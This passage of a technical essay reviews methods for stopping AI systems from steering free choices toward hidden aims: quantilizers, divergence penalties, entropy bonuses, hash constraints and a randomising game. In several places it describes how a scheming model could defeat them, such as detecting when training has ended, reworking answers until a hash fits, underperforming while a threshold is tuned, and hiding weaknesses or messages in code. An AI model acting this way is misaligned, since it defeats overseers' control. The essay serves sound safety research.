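The expected harm from a chosen answer is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from a trusted answer, even if nobody knows what the harm is. If 1 in 10,000 trusted answers is harmful and *q* = 1/100, at most 1 in 100 chosen answers is harmful. The rate reaches 1 in 100 only if every harmful answer scores in the top 1%, from which the system chooses. That rate may be tolerable in a low-stakes setting.

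*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy with the same limit on these ratios has a better guarantee. But the guarantee fails if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as bad. Suppose some of the trusted programmers' habits have hidden harms and others have equally large hidden benefits. These effects average to zero, but a quantilizer might keep the harmful habits and drop the beneficial ones.

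Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring human attempts. They did better than an ordinary optimiser on all three tasks, but only the hopping quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Lack of data may be part of the reason. One of those tasks was pinball, where the top 1% of the 380 human games is only about four.

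Drawing *n* answers from *D* and keeping the one with the highest reward is simpler and gives the same kind of bound. An answer *y* can be chosen only if it is among the *n* draws, which has probability at most *n*·*D*(*y*). The expected harm is therefore at most *n* times the expected harm of a single answer drawn from *D*. For *n* = 100 the factor is 100, the same as for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/100.

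The proof doesn't depend on how the winner is picked, so the bound holds even if a misaligned model picks it. Suppose the Monday team draws two of the six candidates at random and lets the model choose between them. The model can pick a favourable experiment unless both are unfavourable, which happens one time in five. It can therefore pick a favourable one in about 32 of the 40 weeks, instead of all 40.

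How ties are broken also matters, because the formal definition of a quantilizer allows answers with equal rewards to come in any order. All six Monday candidates score nine, so with *q* = 1/2, a model that orders the ties could always keep the three favourable ones. If the overseer breaks ties at random instead, a feature that doesn't affect the reward stays as frequent as it was in *D*, as with the tilting formula, so any slant in *D* remains.

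Quantilizing every answer separately gives much weaker protection against harm that only a combination of answers can cause. With *q* = 1/2, the system can at most double the probability of any one week's answer, but it can multiply the probability of a pattern across all forty weeks by up to 2^40, about a trillion. It could then guarantee forty favourable experiments, which random picks would produce about once in a trillion attempts. The overseer can prevent this by quantilizing whole forty-week plans, but a factor of 2 over forty weeks leaves little room to improve any single recommendation.

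*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) raises a related objection, that quantilizing becomes more dangerous in proportion to its power and takes a lot of computation. To get an answer that only one trusted attempt in a million would match, the overseer needs about a million samples and has to accept a bound on expected harm that is a million times higher.

### Is a quantilizer just an optimiser with few bits?

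One critic argues that quantilizers are no better than narrow outputs, claiming that a quantilizer achieves any goal about as well as a perfect optimiser that has to describe its whole strategy in log₂(1/*q*) bits, plus a constant. log₂(1/*q*) is about 7 bits for *q* = 1/100 and 20 bits for *q* = 1/1,000,000.

A pseudo-random generator can produce a fixed list of strategies. About one in every 1/*q* of them is in the top fraction *q*, so the first such strategy is probably around position 1/*q*. Writing that position down takes about log₂(1/*q*) bits, and the optimiser can send it with a short instruction to use the strategy there. So the optimiser can do about as well as the quantilizer.

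For the converse, suppose the quantilizer's distribution gives more probability to strategies with shorter descriptions. The best strategy of *n* bits then has a probability of at least about 2^(−*n*). A quantilizer with *q* equal to that strategy's probability keeps only strategies at least as good as that one.

This doesn't refute quantilizers, although the critic argues that it does because researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory. The equivalence concerns success at the stated goal, whereas the quantilizer's bound concerns harm that the goal leaves out. An optimiser with 20 bits could use them to specify a short, catastrophic program, and would do so every time if that program scored best. If trusted people would write that program once in a trillion answers, a quantilizer with *q* = 1/1,000,000 would output it at most once in a million.

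The equivalence also requires a distribution that favours short descriptions, whereas the safety bound requires one that people trust. A narrow output can have the same protection if the permitted messages are sampled from *D*, because choosing from 100 such messages is the same as best-of-100 sampling.

### Penalties for moving away from a trusted model

Developers of language models more often use a penalty, usually the KL divergence that appeared in the training formula. Let *w*(*y*) = π(*y*)/*D*(*y*) be the trained model's probability of giving answer *y* divided by the trusted model's. A quantilizer keeps *w* below 1/*q* for every answer. The KL divergence is the average of ln *w* over the trained model's answers, and the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²) is the average of *w* − 1 over the same answers. An answer that is 1,000 times as common in the trained model therefore counts as 999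 in the chi-squared average but only 6.9 in the KL average.

A limit on chi-squared bounds the increase in any cost, known or not:

E_π[*c*] − E_D[*c*] = E_D[(*w* − 1)·(*c* − E_D[*c*])] ≤ √χ²·σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the cost among trusted answers. (The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since χ² is also the average of (*w* − 1)² under *D*.) A limit on KL gives no such bound in general. The table shows the largest share of harmful answers under each kind of limit, if the limit equals the highest value that a quantilizer with *q* = 1/100 can reach.

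| Limit | If 1 in 10,000 trusted answers is harmful | If 1 in 1,000,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Every ratio at most 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared at most 99 | 10% | 1% |
| KL at most 4.6 nats | 57% | 38% |

The choice of divergence matters less for common features. Suppose the trusted source picks a favourable experiment half the time, and a Monday model picks independently each week with a constant slant. If the limits in the table apply to all forty weeks together, the model can average about 27 favourable picks under the chi-squared limit and 29 under the KL limit.

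*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail badly if errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the starting model. For example, suppose the starting model would write a certain long text with probability e^(−10,000), and the reward for that text is 100 million points too high. A model that writes it once in a million answers raises its average reward by 100 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.01. The reward models tested in the paper seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty works much better.

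Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a guarantee for the chi-squared penalty. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward when the starting policy acts. Measure improvements over that policy in standard deviations, again under the starting policy. Then

true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − *r*²)·χ²))/*r*.

If the proxy improves by 2, χ² is 9 and *r* is 0.9, the true reward improves by at least 0.77. If *r* is 0.5 instead, the lower bound is −1.2, so the true reward might fall.

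This divergence compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there, not just how they act once they are in it. The difference matters when small changes accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy penalised the cost of insulin, so a policy gave slightly less of it than the starting policy did. Its individual actions looked similar, but patients' glucose went far outside the healthy range.

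The table gives some of the true rewards that Laidlaw and colleagues measured, where higher is better.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on situations and actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
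| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as on actions | 16.94 |

For glucose, nearly all the gain came from comparing situations, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing situations makes no difference, and the advantage of chi-squared was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Each figure is also for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer who can see only the proxy couldn't identify that strength.

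Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach a similar conclusion for training on a fixed set of human preferences. They prove that with a chi-squared penalty, the amount of data needed to match a good policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. With a KL penalty alone, the amount can depend on the worst-covered policy that training might reach. Their method changes only one line of a standard algorithm.

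None of this helps if developers leave out the KL penalty. In a lecture on current practice, Lambert shows a training run of the open model OLMo 2 with the penalty set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated.

### When the trusted source is only an imitation

The distribution *D* is usually a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that staying close to the imitator may not keep a system close to the people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, and the people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001, but the system's divergence from the people is infinite.

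Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about people and gives more weight to simpler ones. One hypothesis is that people will behave as they always have until some new event happens, and will then do whatever maximises the reward. No past observation counts against this predicted change, because the event has never happened. If adding the change to the hypothesis that people will keep behaving as before takes 100 bits, the imitator must give the new hypothesis at least 2^(−100) times the weight of the original. A system can therefore wait for the event and then pursue nearly maximal reward, while diverging from the imitator by only about 100 bits in total. A developer who allows 0.01 bits of divergence per token would allow 100 bits over 10,000 tokens.

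More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before take extremely long to run out. This result assumes an ideal imitator, but Cohen and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they trained a model with a KL penalty towards a real one, Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral rarely gives simple behaviour a very low probability, and the trained model exploited this. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic. In theory, an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure would avoid the problem, but they had no practical way to build one.

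### Staying close to what people would write next

In the discussion beneath *Unexploitable search*, Ryan Greenblatt proposed tying the AI's answers more directly to what people would write. A person could take over at any point in the AI's answer and continue it as well and as safely as possible. Developers would train a model to imitate these continuations and penalise the AI's KL divergence from that model. People would often be very unlikely to write an answer that hides a subtle trick, so the penalty should discourage such answers even if nobody recognises the trick.

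*An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of Greenblatt's ideas, explains why the person has to continue the AI's own text. Suppose people answer 1% of a billion tasks, and developers train a scheming model on those answers and then use it for the rest. If each answer is a single token, the model can't tell which tasks people have answered, and training soon removes any deliberate failures. The write-up estimates that the model would fail deliberately on at most about one task in ten million.

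In a long answer, however, the model will eventually make a mistake that it can recognise as not human, such as writing 103 lines when every human answer has exactly 100. It can then infer that it is no longer in training and write a harmful ending.

Developers can remedy this by including the model's own mistakes in training. They cut an answer written by the model into chunks of perhaps 200 words and ask people to write the next chunk after each cut. A strange beginning then no longer proves that the model is out of training. The method is close to DAgger, an established method in imitation learning. By the write-up's estimate, it would cost less than ten times as much as a full human answer. For a penalty during RL, the chunks may have to be much shorter, because the RL-trained model's text is easier to distinguish from human writing.

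Even 1% of a billion tasks is ten million tasks, which would take people about 1.7 million hours at ten minutes each, not counting any extra time for chunks. That supports Pfau's earlier objection about the supply of human answers. Pfau also objected that human ability is limited. AI could help people write better continuations, but according to the write-up, the rate of deliberate failures would rise with each round.

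Pfau also asks how long the penalty would take to correct a bad start. If the AI's first lines import an insecure software package, a person who continues writing the program might reasonably keep using it. The penalty would then discourage only the import, and only to the extent that people would be unlikely to choose that package.

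## Making the free choices random

All the limits described so far depend on something people trust, such as a list of safe messages or a supply of human answers. Pfau and Irving want a method for work where neither is available, such as advanced AI research. They propose making the system choose at random among the answers that score well.

### What a random choice achieves

Suppose a request has *N* good answers and the system gives each one with probability 1/*N*. The expected value of any side objective *s* is then (1/*N*)·Σ *s*(*y*), its unweighted average over the good answers *y*. This holds for every *s*, so nobody has to specify the side objective. The choice also carries no message, because its probabilities don't depend on any information the system could encode.

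The Monday team could do this by numbering the six candidates and rolling a die. Over forty weeks it would get between 14 and 26 favourable experiments about 96% of the time. The team has to roll the die itself, because a model that supplied its own "random" numbers could choose them by a secret rule. The list also has to be fair, since a model that wrote it could fill it with favourable candidates.

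Nobody can list all the acceptable versions of a long program and pick one at random, so for most tasks the model would have to be trained to choose randomly. Choosing randomly also doesn't make the answers harmless. If 900 of 1,000 acceptable programs contain a weakness, a random pick contains one 90% of the time.

### Entropy bonuses and variable names

The *entropy* of a policy, −Σ π(*y*)·ln π(*y*), measures how evenly it spreads probability over answers. Developers sometimes add β times the entropy to the reward. This has the same effect as a KL penalty towards a uniform starting policy, so the tilting formula gives π(*y*) ∝ exp(*r*(*y*)/β) as the best policy. Answers with equal reward are then equally likely.

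Pfau and Irving expect that finding this policy is intractable in most cases. A model that hasn't found it can still raise its entropy without becoming safer, for instance by varying variable names. Suppose a program has 20 variables with eight suitable names each, which allows 60 bits of entropy. The program can also use either a secure or an insecure library, which adds one more bit. A model that picks the names at random but always uses the insecure library gets 60 of the 61 bits. With β = 0.02, the missing bit lowers its reward by only 0.014.

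Experiments with entropy bonuses have mostly aimed at better accuracy, but they show the same weakness. *DyJR* (2026) notes that entropy measured token by token cannot distinguish a different method from different wording. In its tests, adding such a bonus changed average accuracy only from 29.8% to 29.7%. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) attributes the small gains from these bonuses to the huge number of possible responses, few of which are good. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), a bonus improved results on Countdown, whose problems have many correct solutions, but worsened them on MATH500, whose problems have fewer.

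Wrong answers vastly outnumber correct ones, so an ordinary bonus can spread probability over many kinds of error. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, therefore count only the correct answers:

*H*_eff = −Σ *r*(*y*)·π(*y*)·ln π(*y*),

where *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To test whether this produced different methods or just more correct answers, they took eight correct answers per problem from each of two models, on 441 mathematics problems, and grouped them by strategy. The model trained with the new bonus used 2.68 strategies per problem, compared with 2.31 for the model trained without it. Its most common strategy still accounted for 61% of the answers, down from 68%.

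That is a modest gain, and the formula still treats every wording as a separate answer, so the 60 bits of variable names would count in full.

A better measure would ignore the names. *EliteReplay* (2026) counts distinct programs by their syntax trees, which describe a program's structure and leave out surface details. But a measure that ignores too many details might miss which function a program calls, which can be the only difference between a secure program and an insecure one.

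### Sampling in proportion to reward

*GFlowNets* learn to produce each answer with a probability proportional to its reward. As *FlowRL* (2025) explains, they build an answer step by step and assign a *flow* to every partial answer. For text written from left to right, the flow is the total reward of all finished answers that begin with that partial answer. At each step, the network picks each possible continuation with a probability proportional to its flow.

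In the earlier example, 960 of the 1,024 acceptable programs use one library and 64 use another. If each program earns a reward of 1, the flows after the first line are 960 and 64. The network should pick the first library 94% of the time and then choose evenly among the 960 programs that use it. Every program then has a probability of 1/1,024.

To choose the first line correctly, however, the network must estimate how many good programs begin with each option, including programs it has never tried. An error in that estimate biases every program it writes.

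Strict proportionality also gives too much weight to poor answers. If a million poor programs each get a reward of 0.1, their total flow is 100,000, and the network writes one of them 99% of the time. Developers can use exp(*r*/β) as the reward instead, but the target is then the same as with an entropy bonus and just as hard to reach.

*GFlowRL* (2026) scales this kind of training to large language models. It anchors its target distribution to a reference model, so any slant in that model that doesn't affect the reward would remain. UK AISI's list of research problems, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, includes the question of whether GFlowNets or entropy bonuses can prevent exploitable search, and names no earlier work on it.

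### Requiring a random hash value

Theoretical computer scientists have another way to force a random choice. The overseer picks a random *hash function*, which turns any text into *k* random-looking bits, and accepts only answers whose bits are all zero. Each answer passes with probability 2^(−*k*). If a request has 1,024 good answers and *k* = 10, one of them passes on average, so the system has almost no choice left. The overseer doesn't need to know how many good answers there are, because it can raise *k* until the reward starts to fall.

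The drawback is that no efficient method is known for finding an answer that passes when *k* is large. Trial and error takes about 2^*k* attempts, which is about a million for 20 bits and about 10^301 for 1,000 bits. Pfau and Irving expect *k* to reach the thousands in practice, since a model could hide its choices in the spacing, comments and variable names of hundreds of lines of code.

A smaller *k* is feasible but easy to get round. UK AISI points out that the model could keep its preferred solution and reword it until the hash fits. With *k* = 20, the model in the library example could keep the insecure library and try about a million of the 2^60 possible sets of variable names to find one that fits. To prevent this, the hash would have to cover only the choices that matter, and nobody knows how to isolate those in general.

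A model could also cheat while the overseer is setting *k*. If the model deliberately does badly once *k* reaches 5, the overseer settles on 4, and the model can still choose from about 64 of the 1,024 good answers.

### The rules of the game

Pfau and Irving propose a game between two AI models, Alice and Bob, in which one wins exactly when the other loses. Alice does the work.

1. Bob sees the request and secretly picks a *classifier*, a rule that marks some outputs as "evil".
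2. Alice gives an answer.
3. If the classifier doesn't mark her answer, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an unmarked answer that scores about as well. Otherwise Alice wins.

"Evil" is only a label here, and Bob can mark whatever he likes. The last rule stops him from marking everything.

Suppose there are four equally good answers, and both players use only those. Bob does best to pick one at random and mark the other three. He can always produce the unmarked answer himself, so Alice wins only if she gives that one. Whichever she gives, she has a one in four chance of winning.

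If Bob's choice is predictable, Alice can give the answer that he most often leaves unmarked. Bob can likewise exploit a predictable Alice by leaving unmarked the answer she gives least often, so her guaranteed share of wins is the probability that she gives that answer.

| How often Alice gives each answer | Her wins against Bob's best reply |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 20% |
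| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 10% |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |

Alice can guarantee a quarter only by playing uniformly. This pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. With *N* good answers, the same argument gives a uniform choice and a winning chance of 1/*N*.

That small chance is a practical problem. With 1,024 good answers, an Alice who chooses uniformly wins about one game in 1,000, while one who always gives the same answer wins none. That difference would be hard to detect during training, and with 2^60 answers it would never appear.

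### Where the bound of one half comes from

The equilibrium makes Alice choose uniformly among the good-scoring answers, but it doesn't limit how many of them are harmful. Pfau and Irving first aim only to ensure that at most half of Alice's outputs are bad. For this they assume that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar visible reward. This would be true, for example, if every bad program were a good program with a subtle flaw that someone could remove without changing the score much.

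If every bad answer can be paired with a different good answer, there are at least as many good answers as bad ones. With *b* bad answers and *g* ≥ *b* good ones, a uniformly random choice is bad with probability *b*/(*b* + *g*) ≤ ½.

This derivation needs the partners to be different, and the assumption as worded doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a program has ten places where a flaw could go unnoticed. Each can be safe or flawed, which gives 1,024 versions with the same score, and only one of them has no flaws. Anyone could repair any of the other 1,023, but the result would always be that one flawless program. Choosing uniformly among the 1,024 versions therefore gives a flawed program 99.9% of the time.

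The bound does hold for each flaw separately. Any version with a flaw in the third place has a partner that differs only there, so exactly half of the versions have that flaw. In 200 programs, a particular flaw would appear about 100 times. This would stop an attack that needs the flaw in 150 of them, because the chance of it appearing that often is less than one in a trillion, but it would not stop an attack that needs only 50.

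### Classifiers written as short prompts

The unrestricted game has the same optimum as an entropy bonus, and the game doesn't make that optimum easier to reach. Pfau and Irving hope that restricting Bob to a small set of classifiers, each defined by a short prompt, will help. A base model computes the probability of Alice's answer with and without Bob's prompt, and the classifier marks the answer if the prompt makes it less likely. Bob's prompt therefore describes the answers that he leaves unmarked. Alice and Bob don't have to exchange messages, which makes training simpler.

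In the library example, Bob might have one prompt for each library. Alice then does best to use each library half the time, even though 960 of the 1,024 programs use the first one. Her variable names make no difference, because no short prompt describes an arbitrary set of names.

The claimed speed-up comes from ignoring such details. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. If prompts whose length grows only as the logarithm of the program's length can describe everything that matters for safety, Bob has far fewer classifiers to try. For example, there are 2^1,000 possible 1,000-bit programs but only about a million 20-bit prompts. If such short prompts are enough, Pfau and Irving expect training to converge exponentially faster than with token entropy.

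The claim is about growth rates, and the absolute numbers can still be large. A prompt of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^50 possible forms. Training would have to find the useful ones without trying them all.

It also depends on the assumption that a short prompt can pick out every kind of harmful output. This seems reasonable for "uses an outdated encryption method" but doubtful for a message hidden with a one-way function, because the base model couldn't recognise the code even if Bob's prompt described it. Bob may also share Alice's hidden aims and avoid the prompts that would expose her, which is a form of exploration hacking. Pfau and Irving acknowledge this risk, and say it is unclear whether the game works well with limited computation and data.

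### Could the game make a good model worse?

Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed the penalty based on human continuations, objects that the game could damage a harmless model. Suppose Bob has two prompts, "this program is secure" and "this program has a planted weakness". If Alice always writes secure programs, Bob uses the weakness prompt, which marks them all. He then writes a flawed program that scores as well, and wins. Alice's best play is to plant a weakness half the time. A model that used to plant one in 90% of its programs would improve, but a model that never did would become much worse.

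Removing the weakness prompt isn't a simple fix, because a set of prompts that can describe secure programs can presumably describe insecure ones too. Greenblatt doesn't see how the game could reduce the harmful share from one half to nearly zero. He would rather reward signs of harmless output directly.

Pfau first replies that most high-scoring answers are probably harmless, so a model that sampled them in proportion to reward would nearly always be good. Greenblatt answers that this relies on the ideal optimum that the short prompts were supposed to replace. Greenblatt seems to be right. If 990 of 1,000 acceptable programs are secure, a uniform choice gives a flawed one 1% of the time, but the two-prompt game still pushes that rate to 50% for Alice.

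Pfau's better reply is that most of Bob's prompts would have nothing to do with safety. If Alice is harmless, Bob would pick whatever she rarely does, such as basing her proposal on a particular paper. If she has a side objective, he would pick prompts that exclude it. He would also prefer narrow prompts to broad ones such as "not secure".

To test this reply, suppose a program is either secure or has one of ten kinds of weakness, and all versions score equally well. It also follows one of 50 harmless designs, any of which can go with any weakness. The table shows what Alice can do without reducing her guaranteed wins.

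| Bob's prompts | Share of secure programs | Share with any one kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Secure" and the ten weaknesses | 9% | 9% |
| The same, plus the 50 designs | 2% to 80% | 2% to 80% |
| Every combination, such as "secure, with design 7" | 9% | 9% |

With only the first 11 prompts, Alice has to satisfy each one equally often. When Bob also has the 50 harmless design prompts, she can't follow every design more than 2% of the time, so 2% is the most she can guarantee, and she loses nothing as long as she satisfies each of the first 11 at least that often. This weaker requirement lets an otherwise harmless Alice write secure programs 80% of the time, which supports Pfau's reply, but it also lets an Alice with a side objective put her favourite weakness in 80% of her programs.

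How well the reply succeeds therefore depends on what the overseer requires. If the overseer requires only variety, the reply succeeds, because Alice has to satisfy each of Bob's prompts some of the time.

If the answers must not share a common direction, the reply succeeds only if Bob's prompts are narrow in the right way and he can see Alice's earlier answers. With the combined prompts, any one weakness appears in about 18 of 200 programs, too few for an attack that needs 50. With the separate design prompts, it could appear in 160. Bob needs to see the earlier answers because copies of Alice could otherwise share one random number and all favour the same weakness, like the Monday model that tosses a single coin for all forty weeks.

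The reply fails if harmful answers must be rare in total. In this example, at least 20% of the programs are flawed whichever prompts Bob has, and 91% are flawed in two of the three cases. Pfau doubts this requirement because it would need many extra prompts that only harmless answers satisfy. Better checking would help, since Bob can't win with a flawed program that visibly scores worse.

Pfau adds that much depends on how far training stops short of the equilibrium. Converging quickly probably requires some idea of which outputs are dangerous, which suggests using the game alongside a penalty for moving away from human imitation or another trusted source. Greenblatt doubts that the game would do better than a penalty for moving away from human continuations.

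### Can language models choose at random?

In the game, Alice must give different answers with the right probabilities, and language models are bad at this unless they are trained for it or given a source of random numbers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked to pick a random whole number from 1 to 100 picked 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When the request ruled out 42, it picked 37 in 52% of attempts.

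*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models more systematically. One task asked a model to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as one third, and another letter otherwise. Foster used nine probabilities between 1% and 99% and compared them with how often the model chose each letter. In a second version of the task, the model could request random numbers between 0 and 1.

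| Model, with reasoning | Average error without random numbers (points) | Average error with random numbers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 |

With random numbers, the models did about as well as possible. Even a perfect sampler would have an average error of about 2.5 points in the first three rows, due to chance, and 1.3 in the others, which had more trials. Without random numbers, the models nearly always chose the more likely letter. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so every time the two probabilities were unequal.

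Showing the models their earlier choices produced a different fault. When told to choose each letter half the time over ten successive decisions, Gemma 4 chose each exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences. Fair coin tosses would split evenly in about 12 of the 48. Anyone who had seen the first nine choices in a sequence could predict the tenth, so a Bob who saw them could exploit the pattern.

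Foster also tested whether models randomise without being told to. In matching pennies, Row wins more by matching Column's choice, and Column wins more by not matching. Foster multiplied Row's prize for one of the matches, "Top" with "Left", by a number *k*. If Row plays Top with probability *p* and the basic prize is 1, Column expects *p* + 2(1 − *p*) from Left and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from Right. These are equal only when *p* is one half, so Row should play Top half the time whatever *k* is.

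At *k* = 8 and without random numbers, the six models played Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies. People in an earlier experiment played it 96% of the time. Foster read 16 of Gemma 4's replies at higher values of *k*, and in every one the model worked out the equilibrium but then argued for a single action.

Access to random numbers helped only the models that used them. Gemma 4 requested them in 98% of its decisions at *k* = 2, but in only 7% at *k* = 4 and *k* = 8. An opponent who had studied the models' choices could still earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium against four of the six models, but had no clear gain against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

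Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, found something similar in a card-like game about racing horses, where each model could choose a random move in every round. Weaker models ignored this option. Stronger ones used it more often when the prompt told them that random play was the equilibrium, but went back to predictable strategies against weak opponents. An overseer who wants a random choice should therefore draw the number and decide beforehand how it will be used, rather than leave either step to the model.

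These tests involved models that nobody had trained to randomise, whereas the game would train Alice. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, show that training can help. They sample 64 answers to the same request and reward each answer *x* by

2·(*q*(*x*) − *p̂*(*x*)),

where *q*(*x*) is the target probability and *p̂*(*x*) is the share of the other 63 answers that are the same. If the target is 50% heads and 48 of the other 63 answers are heads, another "heads" gets a reward of −0.52. Answers that are too common therefore lose probability, and rare ones gain it.

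Before training, a small model gave "heads" a probability of 68% for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. After training, it gave 4.1%, still about eight times the correct probability. On five families of distributions that it had not seen in training, its sampling error fell by 36%, with almost no loss of general ability.

This method needs a known target and a finite list of outcomes. Research advice and long programs have neither, so the game relies on Bob to find the answers that Alice gives too rarely.

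### The vulnerable-code test

Resolution, a research organisation that Irving and Pfau helped to found in 2026, warns that debate is useless if practical training can't reach debate's safe equilibria. The same applies to the randomising game, so a proof about its equilibrium can't replace an experiment.

When asked how close the method was to working, Pfau described an experiment. Researchers would first train a model to imitate code with security weaknesses, then train it with the game. He would be fairly confident that the method was useful if the model's rate of weaknesses returned to the baseline after a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of vulnerable examples. Pfau and Irving also want to compare the game with entropy penalties by having testers try to make a model pursue one aim across many requests. In 2025 they said they would soon publish a possible test procedure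 and datasets. No results from either experiment seem to have appeared by December 2026.

The vulnerable-code test would be more informative with a second starting model that rarely writes insecure code. Suppose the baseline rate of insecure code is 30%, the model trained on vulnerable code starts at 90% and the second model starts at 2%. If Greenblatt's objection holds in practice, the game would push both models towards 50%, and about 90 programs from each would be enough to distinguish 50% from 30%. Researchers who tested only the first model might count its fall from 90% as a success and miss that the game makes the second model write more insecure code.
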